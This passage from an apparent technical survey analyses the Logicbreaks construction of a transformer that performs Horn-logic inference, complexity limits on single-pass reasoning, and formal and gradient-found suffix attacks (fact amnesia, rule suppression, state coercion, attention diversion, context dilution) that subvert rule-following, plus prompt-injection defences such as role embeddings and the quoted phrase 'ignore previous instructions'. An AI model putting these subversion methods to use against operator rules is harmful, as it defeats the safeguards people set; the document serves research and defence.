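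Each rule takes up one position in the input, as the vector (α, β). The last position holds the current state as (0, s), a rule with no premises whose conclusions are the known propositions. The model has no position vectors, so the order of the rules makes no difference.

The first task is to find out which rules apply. At the last position, the query matrix picks out s, and a constant vector subtracts 1 from each entry. The resulting query, s − 1, has a 0 for each known proposition and a −1 for each unknown one. The key at position j is λαⱼ, where the positive number λ controls how sharp the attention is. The attention score is then

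$$\lambda\,(s-\mathbf 1)\cdot\alpha_j=-\lambda\times(\text{number of premises of rule } j \text{ that are still unknown}).$$

λ also absorbs the usual division by √d. The score is zero when the rule applies and −λ or lower otherwise. At the start of the crafting example, the fishing-rod recipe scores −2λ because both string and stick are missing.

Softmax then gives the m positions that apply, which all score zero, an equal weight of about 1/m each. Any other position gets at most e^(−λ). The state's own position always applies because it has no premises, so m is at least 1. As λ grows, the weights approach those of average hard attention. Hard attention that picks a single position even when several tie could apply only one rule per round and would violate maximality.

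The value at position j is μβⱼ, where μ is a second constant. Averaging the values gives μ/m times the sum of the applicable conclusions, and the residual connection adds the old state s. Propositions that belong in the next state then have clearly positive entries, and all others have entries close to zero. The size of an entry depends on how many rules reach the same conclusion, because the model adds conclusions instead of combining them with "or".

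The feed-forward block removes these differences. It sends every number up to 1/3 to 0 and every number from 2/3 upwards to 1, with a straight line in between. Four hidden units per entry are enough. With r(x) = max(x, 0), one way to write the function is

$$\mathrm{clamp}(x)=x-r(x)+r(-x)+3\,r\!\left(x-\tfrac13\right)-3\,r\!\left(x-\tfrac23\right).$$

The first x comes from the residual connection, and the four other terms are the hidden units.

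A program then reads the new state from the second half of the last vector, appends it to the input as a new position, and runs the model again. The old states stay in the input and still apply, but they only repeat what is already known.

### A worked example

Take three propositions, A, B and C, with the rules A→B and B→C and the fact A. Let λ = 10 and μ = 4. The state is s = (1, 0, 0), so the query is (0, −1, −1).

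| Position | α | β | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.49999 | (0, 4, 0) |
| B→C | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | −10 | 0.00002 | (0, 0, 4) |
| fact A | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.49999 | (4, 0, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is about (2, 2, 0.0001). Adding the old state gives (3, 2, 0.0001), and the feed-forward block turns this into (1, 1, 0), which represents the correct new state, {A, B}.

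The second round has four positions, and all apply, so each has a weight of 1/4. The average is (2, 2, 1), and adding the state (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 3, 1). The block turns this into (1, 1, 1), so the model has derived C. A third round returns the same state.

If the weighting is not sharp enough, the model can infer a fact too early. With λ = 1 in the first round, the rule B→C would get a weight of about 0.16 even though B is still unknown. The entry for C would be 0.62, which lies between the two thresholds, and the block would output 0.86, so C would count as mostly known one round too early.

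### Why the weights depend on the length of the context

Averaging makes each rule contribute less as more rules apply. In the example, a new conclusion that only one rule supports gets an entry of 4/m when m positions apply. The entry is at least 2/3 if m is six or less. If m is twelve, the entry falls to 1/3 and the block rounds it down to zero, so the conclusion is lost even though its rule applies and nobody has attacked the model.

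A larger μ fixes this. If up to N_max positions may apply, μ has to be about 2N_max/3. But a larger μ also amplifies the small weights on rules that don't apply, and together these could add as much as μN_max e^(−λ) to an entry that should be zero. Keeping this below 1/3 requires λ to be at least about ln(2N_max²). For a thousand positions, μ is about 667 and λ about 14.5. For a million, they are about 667,000 and 28. The value scale μ therefore has to grow in proportion to the context length, while the sharpness λ only has to grow with its logarithm. Xue and colleagues let both grow at least in proportion to N_max, which is simpler but makes λ larger than necessary.

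The theorem therefore describes a family of transformers, with different weights for each maximum length and a different width for each number of propositions. Strobl and colleagues regard weights that depend on the input length as a strong assumption, because it would require training a new model for each maximum length.

The construction also works with infinitely many sets of weights. The first half of the last vector is always zero, so half of the combined query-key matrix never affects the result and can contain any numbers. This freedom makes the construction somewhat less artificial, since a trained matrix is unlikely to contain the blocks of zeros in the original proof.

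The theorem shows that 2n entries are enough, but not that they are necessary. Xue and colleagues call the figure tight because small models that they trained with fewer entries often performed poorly. However, training may have missed weights that work with fewer entries. Counting bits doesn't rule out such weights either, because a real number can hold much more than one bit.

### One round is easy, many rounds are hard

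The reasoner runs once per round. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry they need, suggests that a transformer can't, in general, skip the intermediate states and give the final answer in a single pass.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the input's length. Deciding whether a proposition follows from Horn rules and facts is in P, since forward chaining takes at most n rounds. It is also P-complete, which means that a program with very little memory can convert any other problem in P into it. Textbooks usually state this for the related problem Horn-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of Horn clauses. The two problems are interchangeable because a proposition follows from the rules and facts exactly when adding "this proposition is false" produces a contradiction.

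The relevant class for a single pass is TC⁰, the set of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. The circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. Transformers fit into this class because they have a fixed number of layers, and these circuits can do the sums, products and divisions in attention in a fixed number of steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves this for softmax transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) extends the proof to some models whose weights grow with the input.

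TC⁰ lies inside L, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a fixed-depth transformer could decide every Horn inference problem in one pass, L would equal P. Most computer scientists believe that L is smaller than P, though nobody has proved it.

A single round of inference is much easier. After a little preparation, a circuit can check each rule's premises with one layer of AND gates and combine the conclusions with one layer of OR gates, without majority gates. The difficulty comes entirely from chaining rounds, because each round depends on the result of the previous one.

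Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how much a model gains by writing intermediate tokens before its answer. For an input of N tokens, their results and earlier ones give the following picture:

| Intermediate tokens | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log N | only problems in L |
| about N | every regular language, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
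| a polynomial in N | exactly the problems in P |

Regular languages are those that a finite automaton can recognise, and context-sensitive languages are a much larger class. Horn-clause satisfiability is one of the paper's examples of a problem that becomes solvable with polynomially many tokens. A logarithmic number of tokens appears to help very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem where it makes a difference.

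The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, using one token per step. It assumes average hard attention, precision that grows logarithmically with total length, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a form of pre-layer normalisation that can act on selected parts of a vector. Like the Logicbreaks theorem, it concerns hand-chosen weights.

The Logicbreaks reasoner writes out a whole proof state after each round of inference. A language model cannot fit that much into one token. A GPT-2 token carries fewer than 16 bits, so the model has to spread a state with hundreds of propositions over many tokens, in sentences such as "I have Sheep, and so I can create Wool".

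A model that must answer immediately will therefore make mistakes on some sets of rules, even without an attacker, unless L equals P. This result applies when inputs can be arbitrarily long, so a given model may still handle every set of rules that fits into its context. The theorem doesn't give a length at which the mistakes begin.

A task's membership in TC⁰ also doesn't reliably indicate that transformers will do it well. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. For example, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones is in TC⁰, but their small transformers failed to fit even the training data. Altabaa et al. attribute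 this failure to an obstacle in training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express, so a theory may correctly predict that transformers will fail at a task but be wrong about why.

Their comparison also supports using softmax attention in the reasoner. In theories based on hard attention, a head looks at only one position and can't aggregate over the whole input, so these theories wrongly predict that transformers can't learn to tell whether most bits in a string are ones. C-RASP, a theory that allows only uniform averages, wrongly predicts that they can't learn a task that requires looking up earlier tokens by their content. The reasoner relies on both abilities when it matches premises against the state and then averages over all the matches.

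### Depth, precision and normalisation

The limit on a single pass assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length. They prove that such transformers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected, which fixed-depth transformers can't do under standard assumptions.

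Horn inference is closely related to graph connectivity when every rule has a single premise. The rules are then arrows between propositions, and a proposition follows from a fact if a path of arrows leads from the fact to it. A model can repeatedly join two stretches of such a path into one, doubling the length covered each time, instead of following one arrow at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs with up to 128 points and 80 layers for graphs with up to 2.1 billion, which is encouraging for practical models. Each doubling of the number of points requires two more layers. They use average hard attention and weights chosen for the task. Rules with two or more premises are harder because a path no longer describes the derivation. For example, the fishing rod needs both string and a stick, and each has its own derivation. General Horn inference is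 P-complete, and computer scientists doubt that any P-complete problem can be solved in a few parallel steps.

Higher precision doesn't take a transformer with a fixed number of layers beyond TC⁰. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proves this for softmax transformers even if the number of bits per value grows polynomially with the input's length.

Low numerical precision limits transformers less than earlier constructions suggested. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) build softmax transformers that simulate Turing machines with rounded internal values and attention weights. The transformers' depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about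 10³⁸ tokens.

The method depends on keeping attention scores well apart. Earlier constructions in which the gaps between scores shrink would need very large weights to work with softmax. Logicbreaks avoids this problem because its scores are always whole multiples of λ. Its weights have to grow mainly because the model averages over many rules at once.

Brösamle and Eckstein also consider models that periodically write a summary and discard the earlier text. The required model size then depends on how much memory the computation uses instead of how long it runs. In an experiment with Sudoku, small models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text became too long. Larger models handled long texts better, but going from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference. Forward chaining is well suited to summaries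 because the latest proof state contains everything in the earlier ones. If the program deleted the old states, the number of positions in the reasoner would not grow with the number of rounds.

Layer normalisation, which the reasoner leaves out, can change how large the weights need to be. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text of up to L characters. As in the reasoner, softmax divides by a total that grows with the input, and the rest of the model has to undo the division. Without normalisation, the largest weight vector must therefore grow in proportion to L. If a plain normalisation follows the attention, the growth is L^(3/2), but if the normalisation's scale and shift constants are learned, it is only L^(3/4).

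Plain normalisation before the attention is worse, because it limits the attention scores. With fixed query and key matrices, no weights of any size give the right count beyond a certain length. The Logicbreaks key matrix, however, contains the factor λ and could restore large scores. The result still suggests that adding normalisation to the reasoner would require changing other weights too.

### Rules that the construction leaves out

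Propositional Horn logic has no quantifiers such as "for all" or "there exists". An operator who wants a chatbot to refuse every request about weapons therefore has to supply a separate rule for each kind of request, or rely on something else to recognise that a request is about weapons. If quantifiers were allowed, forward chaining, which applies every rule in every round, may never finish. For example, given the rule "every person has a parent who is a person", the fact that someone is a person produces an endless series of new facts.

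Horn rules also can't have negative premises. "If the user has not confirmed their age, refuse" is equivalent to "the user has confirmed their age or the model refuses", and a Horn clause can assert at most one such alternative. An operator could supply a separate proposition, "age unconfirmed", as a fact, but forward chaining never removes facts, so the refusal would remain in force after the user confirmed their age. Rules can have a contradiction as their conclusion, which lets an operator state that two propositions can't both be true.

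The reasoner also receives each rule already encoded as a vector of zeros and ones. A language model has to extract the rule from a sentence that spans many positions, and it can get the rule wrong before any inference begins.

Xue and colleagues consider only rules stated in the prompt, which is the most important limitation for jailbreaks. A chat model's refusal to explain how to build a bomb usually comes from safety training, which stores the behaviour in the weights. A rule stored this way has no position of its own in the input and no attention score that depends on its premises, so the construction doesn't describe how the model applies it or how a prompt could defeat it.

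## How the inference construction is subverted

The hand-built reasoner applies its rules correctly when its input consists of encoded rules and a state. Xue and colleagues also prove that an attacker who can append two vectors of any kind can make the reasoner violate monotonicity, maximality or soundness. These attacks use vectors with negative entries, which no encoded rule has. An attacker limited to encoded rules can do much less, although a long enough suffix still causes errors.

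### The three suffixes

Each suffix has two rows. The first is the attack. The second repeats the known facts Φ, because the reasoner reads its current state from the last position. The definition of an attack requires the starting state to stay the same, so the attacker can't simply replace the facts. With premises on the left and conclusions on the right, the suffixes are

$$\Delta_{\text{amnesia}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&-\kappa\delta\\0&\Phi\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Delta_{\text{suppression}}=\begin{bmatrix}\alpha&-\beta\\0&\Phi\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Delta_{\text{coercion}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&\kappa(2s^\star-1)\\0&\Phi\end{bmatrix}.$$

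Fact amnesia erases a set δ of known facts. Rule suppression cancels the rule (α, β). State coercion forces the next state to be s* by using the vector 2s* − 1, which has a 1 for each proposition in s* and a −1 for each proposition not in s*. The positive number κ is the strength of the attack.

The earlier example has the rules A→B and B→C, the fact A, sharpness λ = 10 and value scale μ = 4. The correct next state is {A, B}. With any of the three suffixes, four rows apply: A→B, the two copies of the fact, and the attack row. Each gets a quarter of the attention, and the value scale multiplies its conclusions by four, so each row adds its conclusions exactly once. B→C has almost no effect because B is still unknown.

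| Attack | Conclusions of the attack row | Total for (A, B, C) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia against A, κ = 4 | (−4, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | {B} |
| Rule suppression of A→B | (0, −1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | {A} |
| State coercion to {C}, κ = 4 | (−4, −4, 4) | (−1, −3, 4) | {C} |

The totals include the old state, and the feed-forward block turns them into zeros and ones with the same thresholds as before, 1/3 and 2/3.

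The state {B} omits a known fact, and the state {A} omits the conclusion of a rule that applied. The state {C} contains a proposition that no rule supports yet and omits A and B, so it violates all three properties.

The theorem covers only the first step, but in this example the damage lasts because the attack row stays in the input. After fact amnesia, the second round gives {B, C}, still without A. After rule suppression, the second round gives {A} again, so the reasoner never derives C either.

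### Adding where logic takes "or"

All three attacks work because the reasoner adds conclusions together, whereas logic combines them with "or". In logic, once one rule has added B to the state, no other rule can remove it. A sum gives the same answer as long as no conclusion is negative, but a negative one can lower the total.

How strong the attack must be depends on how often the input asserts the fact. Suppose m rows apply, including the attack row, and c of them assert a known fact. Fact amnesia erases it if

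$$1+\frac{\mu}{m}(c-\kappa)\le\frac13,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \kappa\ge c+\frac{2m}{3\mu}.$$

In the example, c = 2 and m = 4, so κ must be at least 8/3. As long as the input stays within the length for which μ was chosen, the last term is at most 1, so a strength of c + 1 is always enough. The attacker therefore needs to know only an upper limit on c. Several weak rows can also replace a strong one, and in this example three rows of strength 1 erase A.

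Rule suppression has no parameter for the strength of the cancelling row, and a single such row fails if a second rule leads to the same fact. Suppose the facts are A and D, and the rules are A→B and D→B. The row that cancels A→B leaves one of the two contributions to B. Five rows now apply, so the total for B is 4/5, which the feed-forward block turns into 1, and the reasoner still derives B. A second cancelling row, or a single row of double strength, would prevent that derivation.

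A more basic problem is that the formal version of the theorem, as printed, covers no cases. It requires a rule (α, β) whose premises are all in Φ and whose conclusions include something outside Apply(Φ), the correct next state. No such rule exists, because Apply(Φ) by definition contains the conclusions of every rule whose premises are in Φ. The condition should presumably require a conclusion outside Φ. The theorem also refers to a sufficiently large κ, but κ doesn't appear in the suffix. The attack works even when several applicable rules lead to the new fact if the suffix's conclusions are −κβ and κ is at least the number of those rules.

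The condition for state coercion is slightly too weak. It allows any target other than Apply(Φ), but in the example, the target {A} produces a sound state, since everything in it is derivable. A target violates soundness only if it includes a proposition outside Apply(Φ).

### What an attacker can do with valid rules

A valid row contains only zeros and ones. Xue and colleagues describe their use of negative entries as a simplifying assumption. They argue that attacks really operate on a model's embeddings and that some token embeddings may play the role of negative values. The theorem can neither prove nor disprove this claim, which is about trained language models. The next two results are not in their paper but can be derived from the construction.

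The first is that an attacker who appends only valid rows cannot delete a fact or cancel a rule, provided the input stays within the length limit. The original input contains the rules Γ and the facts Φ. After the attacker adds a set of rules Γ′ and repeats the facts, the input is exactly what one would write down to run the reasoner on a larger set of rules:

$$\Gamma\;\cup\;\Gamma'\;\cup\;\{\text{the premise-free rule that asserts }\Phi\}.$$

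The reasoner is correct for every set of rules, including this larger one, so it keeps all known facts and applies every applicable rule, including those in Γ. Fact amnesia and rule suppression are therefore impossible.

An attacker can violate soundness by adding new rules. Adding a row that has no premise and concludes C makes the reasoner output {A, B, C} after one round, a result that doesn't follow from the original rules. In the bomb example, the operator's rule leads to refusal, and the attacker can add a rule with the same premise that leads to compliance. The reasoner then derives both "refuse" and "comply". Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on how the surrounding program handles a state that contains both, which the logic doesn't specify.

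An attacker can also break the reasoner just by making the input longer. A newly derived fact that only one rule supports gets a total of μ/m, where m is the number of applicable rows. With μ = 4 and thirteen applicable rows, the total is 4/13, which is below the threshold of 1/3. In the example, an attacker can reach thirteen by adding ten more copies of the fact A before the final one. Every row is valid and true, but the reasoner outputs {A} and never derives B. Later rounds don't help, because each one adds another applicable row.

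In general, the fact disappears once m reaches 3μ. The smallest μ that works up to N_max positions is about 2N_max/3, so if the developer has chosen that value, the attacker needs about 2N_max applicable rows. A program that rejects inputs longer than N_max therefore blocks the attack completely. The residual connection adds the old state at full strength, so dilution can't remove facts that are already known, and no valid suffix, whatever its length, can cause fact amnesia.

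This is the same averaging effect that makes a prompt's influence fade in a long text. Unlike rule suppression, the attack weakens every conclusion that has only one supporting rule, so the attacker can't target one such rule and leave the others working.

### Drawing attention away from a rule

Softmax weights add up to one, so a row that attracts more attention leaves less for the others. Xue and colleagues prove that an attacker can use this against a broad class of weights. They split the combined query-key matrix into four blocks, one for each pairing of premises and conclusions. The last position holds the vector (0, s), so its score for a row (α, β), without the constants in the query, is

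$$s^\top M_{ba}\,\alpha+s^\top M_{bb}\,\beta.$$

The theorem says that if M_ba is invertible, then for every rule (α, β) there is an attack row with conclusions −β that scores higher than the rule, whatever non-empty set of facts is known. (The printed version names the block M_ab, but in the model's own score formula that block multiplies the first half of the last vector, which is zero.)

To prove it, choose the attack row's premises as

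$$\alpha_{\text{atk}}=t\,M_{ba}^{-1}\mathbf 1,$$

where **1** is a vector of ones and t is a positive number. The first part of the attack row's score is then t times the number of known propositions, which is at least t. Nothing else in the comparison depends on t, and there are only finitely many states, so a large enough t makes the attack row win for all of them. Since t has no upper limit, neither does the margin.

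Learned weights usually meet the invertibility condition because they are not exactly low rank, only close to it. But the proof also assumes that the attacker can use premises of any size. Layer normalisation before the attention would limit their size, and therefore the margin.

In the hand-built reasoner, M_ba is λ times the identity matrix, so it is invertible, but the theorem still doesn't give an attack because it leaves out the constants in the query. The reasoner subtracts 1 from every entry of the state, which makes the score λ(s − **1**)·α. A known proposition contributes nothing to this score, however large its entry in α, and an unknown one lowers it. The row from the proof therefore never scores above zero, the score of every applicable rule. There is no particular reason to expect learned constants to cancel the gain from known propositions so exactly. The suppression attack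 on the hand-built reasoner doesn't depend on attention, since its row has the same premises as the target and receives the same weight.

In the hand-built reasoner, a row can still draw attention away from the rules, but only if it has a negative premise. In the example, a row with premises (0, −1, 0) and no conclusions scores +10, because B is unknown and two minus signs cancel. The row receives 99.99% of the attention and blocks every rule, so the reasoner outputs {A}. A valid row can't do this, because its score is never above zero.

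### Do instructions have any privileged status?

The reasoner processes every row with the same matrices, whether the operator or the attacker wrote it. In the essay *Token Democracy* (January 2025), Young argues that this is the underlying weakness of all transformers. A transformer embeds safety instructions and user text with the same table, passes them through the same attention and feed-forward layers, and has no built-in way to give one priority over the other. On this view, training can make a model more likely to follow its instructions but can't guarantee that it will.

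The essay states an "Adversarial Override" theorem. For any safety instruction p and any behaviour, there is said to be an adversarial input n′ that makes the behaviour more likely than p followed by some benign input n does:

$$P(\text{behaviour}\mid n')>P(\text{behaviour}\mid p,\,n).$$

Young acknowledges that the supporting argument is a conjecture, not a formal proof. Even if it were proved, the inequality would show little, because its left-hand side omits the safety instruction, so it compares an attack on an unprotected model with an innocent request to a protected one. To show an override, it would need p before n′ as well. The essay also claims that the gap can be made arbitrarily large, which is impossible for probabilities. Part of the argument relies on transformers being universal approximators, but that result is about choosing weights, and the attacker has to work with fixed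 weights.

The hand-built reasoner shows that treating all rows equally does not necessarily let an attacker override an operator's rule. It has no position vectors and treats all rows identically, yet no valid suffix within the length limit can cancel an operator's rule. Equal treatment does mean that the attacker's rules count as much as the operator's. Natural language is riskier than Horn logic because it has sentences such as "ignore previous instructions". A model that has learned to obey them has something like a negative row, which an attacker can write using only ordinary words.

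*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives a more formal version of the argument. It concerns prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should only process, such as a web page. Pant et al. want decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded, so adding a meaningless suffix to a request should not change the decision.

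One step of their proof asks how well anyone could tell from a vector inside the model whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A TV of 0.9 would mean at least 5% errors. For token embeddings the distributions must overlap, since a word like "you" has the same embedding in an instruction and in a web page. Deeper in the network, the vector for "you" also reflects the words before it, including any marker that opens a section of untrusted text. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions still overlap there, so the result for deeper layers depends on that assumption.

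They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee the property, partly because finite training can't certify a model's behaviour for infinitely many encodings. A model can still satisfy their definition, for example by refusing everything, though it would then be useless.

### Marking instructions and data separately

Most chat systems separate roles with tags made of special tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these tags as the intended defence against prompt injection, but reports that human testers and adaptive attacks often succeed nearly 100% of the time, even on models with near-perfect benchmark scores. The tags are only a few tokens in a long text, and an attacker may be able to imitate them. Some researchers have therefore changed the embeddings so that every token carries a mark that the surrounding software sets and the attacker can't type.

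In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a different vector for system instructions, user instructions, outside data and the model's own output. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and tried to make it print the word "hacked" by hiding instructions in the data. When the training data contained no attacks, the model resisted 66% of attempts on average, compared with 51% for a model that had only special delimiter tokens. Training on examples of attacks made a much larger difference, raising resistance to similar attacks to 99% with delimiters alone. The role vectors could add almost nothing to that, but they raised resistance to less familiar attacks from 83% to 90%.

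The role vectors also needed the delimiters. In a wider test of 17 kinds of attack, using training data that contained no attacks, adding the vectors without delimiters left average resistance at about 25%, while adding them to delimiters doubled it to 51%. Attacks refined automatically by another language model still succeeded 30% to 65% of the time, depending on the training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against adaptive jailbreaks.

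In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) use a fixed rotation instead. Their method groups the entries of each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Instruction tokens keep their normal embeddings. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. They tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on ordinary instructions without attack examples.

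To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. The rotation raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over a standard model with delimiters. It also lowered the average success rate of prompt injections:

| Benchmark | Standard model | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
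| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

The effect varies between models. On the unfamiliar StruQ attacks, the success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 45% to 50%. When the user was the attacker, the average success rate fell by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, by under three on a third, and not at all on the fourth.

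Zverev and colleagues also checked that the rotation itself was responsible. When they gave the injected instruction normal embeddings and changed nothing else, the model followed it almost twice as often. They found no consistent benefit from Wu and colleagues' learned role vectors. The mark left by those vectors was perfectly readable in the first layer but faded in later ones. Both groups tested Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B but used different training data, and it isn't clear whether that explains why their results disagree.

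These experiments are relevant to the assumption that trusted and untrusted vectors overlap. With the rotation, a simple linear classifier could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer, and the models remained about as useful as before. Yet many attacks still succeeded, which shows that a token can influence a model's decisions even when the model has a clear signal of where the token came from.

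Suppose that, in the hand-built reasoner, the program gives each row an extra entry, set to 1 for untrusted text, and the weights subtract 10 from the score of every row marked this way. A valid untrusted row then has almost no effect. But an attacker who can choose the rest of the vector freely can include a premise of −1 for the unknown proposition B, which adds 10 to the score and cancels the penalty. The fact-amnesia row of strength 4 then works as before. A hard mask would stop this attack by setting the attention weight to exactly zero. Pant and colleagues therefore exempt hard masks from their theorem, along with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text and external programs that make the decisions.

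However, a hard mask that blocks all untrusted rows also blocks facts that a user legitimately supplies, because a fact in the reasoner is a rule without premises. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the general problem as an open research question: how to let a model take information from untrusted text without letting the text change its goals or permissions.

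## Small transformers trained on the inference task

The hand-built reasoner's weaknesses could be specific to its weights, which were not trained, so Xue and colleagues also trained small transformers on the same task and attacked those. Fact amnesia and rule suppression still work after a small change, but state coercion in its theoretical form does not. How far these results apply to rule-following depends on whether the trained models learned to follow rules, and similar models have often learned something else.

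### The training task

These learned reasoners use the GPT-2 architecture, reduced to one layer and one attention head. Xue and colleagues removed the position vectors, as in the hand-built version, but kept layer normalisation. They trained each model for 8,192 steps on batches of 512 prompts, or about 4.2 million prompts. This took roughly an hour on one graphics card.

Each prompt contains 32 rules. Purely random rules seldom lead to a derivation of any length, so six of the 32 always follow the same pattern:

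$$A\to B,\quad A\to C,\quad A\to D,\quad B\wedge C\to E,\quad C\wedge D\to F,\quad E\wedge F\to G$$

The only fact is always A. The first round adds B, C and D, the second adds E and F, and the third adds G. The program chooses new propositions for these letters in every prompt, so A may be the fifth entry of the vector in one prompt and the fortieth in the next. The other 26 rules are random, except that each has an eighth proposition, H, among its premises. No rule derives H, so these 26 never apply.

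A prediction counts as correct only if all n entries of the state are right. Models whose vectors had at least 2n entries, the size of the hand-built reasoner, were consistently accurate over all three rounds. Accuracy began to drop in smaller models. Ordinary training can therefore find weights that do this task well at the size the theorem specifies.

But a model could also do well on this data without learning the logic. (This argument is not in the paper.) When one of the six fixed rules has two premises, both always become known in the same round, so the model never sees a fixed rule with only one of its two premises satisfied. The random rules have an unknown premise, but they are easy to recognise by their length, since they average about four premises and three conclusions, whereas the fixed rules have one or two premises and one conclusion.

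Suppose a model keeps its known facts and applies any rule that contains at most three propositions and has at least one known premise. By a rough count, it would get every state right in about 95% of prompts with 64 propositions. But given the rule P∧Q→R and only the fact P, it would derive R, which violates soundness even without an attacker. The trained models may well do better, but high accuracy on prompts of this one design isn't enough to show that they do.

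### The theoretical suffixes after layer normalisation

The plain two-row suffixes fail against the learned reasoners. They rely on large entries, which normalisation scales down before the attention layer uses them.

Xue and colleagues got around this by repeating the attack row, since normalisation limits each copy's contribution but not the number of copies. If five legitimate rows apply and every row gets equal attention, one attack row receives a sixth of the total, while twenty copies together receive four fifths.

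With enough copies, fact amnesia made the models forget A, and rule suppression made them ignore C∧D→F. Success rates were high over 16,384 samples, even though only exact matches counted. Under this strict measure, more copies sometimes lowered the success rate. When Xue and colleagues instead counted any departure from the correct output, the success rate mostly rose with the number of copies.

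State coercion, with a randomly chosen target state, failed however often they repeated the row. Repetition did make the outputs for different prompts more alike, so the suffix could drown out the prompt without controlling what replaced it. (As printed, the repeated suffix also ends with another attack row instead of the known facts, which would break the paper's own condition that the starting state stay the same.)

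The paper doesn't explain why this attack fails, but normalisation may again be responsible. Normalisation subtracts the mean and rescales the row, so adding the same number to every entry or dividing every entry by the same positive number doesn't change the result. The coercion row has zeros as premises and κ(2s* − 1) as conclusions. Adding κ to every entry and then dividing by κ gives ones as premises and 2s* as conclusions. After normalisation, the attack row is indistinguishable from a rule that requires every proposition to be known, and a competent reasoner would give such a rule little attention. This explanation assumes that the rows reach the normalisation unaltered, with no learned embedding before it.

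### Suffixes found by gradient descent

Xue and colleagues also used an optimiser to find the suffix. It adjusted two rows of real numbers to bring the model's outputs as close as possible to a chosen sequence of three wrong states. All the models had vectors of 2n entries.

| Propositions (n) | Amnesia success | Suppression success | Coercion success | Attention on the suppressed rule, without → with attack |
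|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 → 0.16 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.27 → 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.25 → 0.13 |

Coercion is therefore possible, but not with the row from the theorem. The optimised suffixes partly resemble the theoretical ones. In the amnesia suffixes, the entries for the targeted facts were on average five to eight times as large as the others. The entries of the coercion suffixes were at least ten times as large as those of the prompt.

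Xue and colleagues take the fall in attention as evidence that the optimised attacks suppress a rule by drawing attention away from it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any added row that attracts attention has the same effect. If each of the two new rows received as much attention as the suppressed rule, a weight of 0.29 would fall to 0.29/(1 + 2 × 0.29), or about 0.18. The same calculation gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.17 for the other three models. These results are close to the measured values except in the smallest model. A comparison with two harmless extra rows would show how much of the drop is specific to the attack. The suppressed rule also keeps 13% to 18% of the attention, so the suffix may also be cancelling the rule's conclusion, as the theoretical row does.

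In all these experiments the attacker writes arbitrary real vectors, unlike anything in the model's training data, so the experiments don't test what an attacker could do with valid rules. The hand-built reasoner is protected against attacks that use valid rules only because it is right for every set of rules, so a learned reasoner that is right only on familiar sets lacks this protection.

### High accuracy without the correct algorithm

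Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, had already shown that accuracy can be misleading on this task. They used BERT, a transformer from 2018 that processes a whole text at once. Each problem consisted of facts, Horn rules and a query, written in a fixed template with adjectives as propositions ("Alice is happy"). BERT had to predict in a single pass whether the query followed from the facts and rules. The problems had up to 30 propositions and needed at most six rounds of forward chaining.

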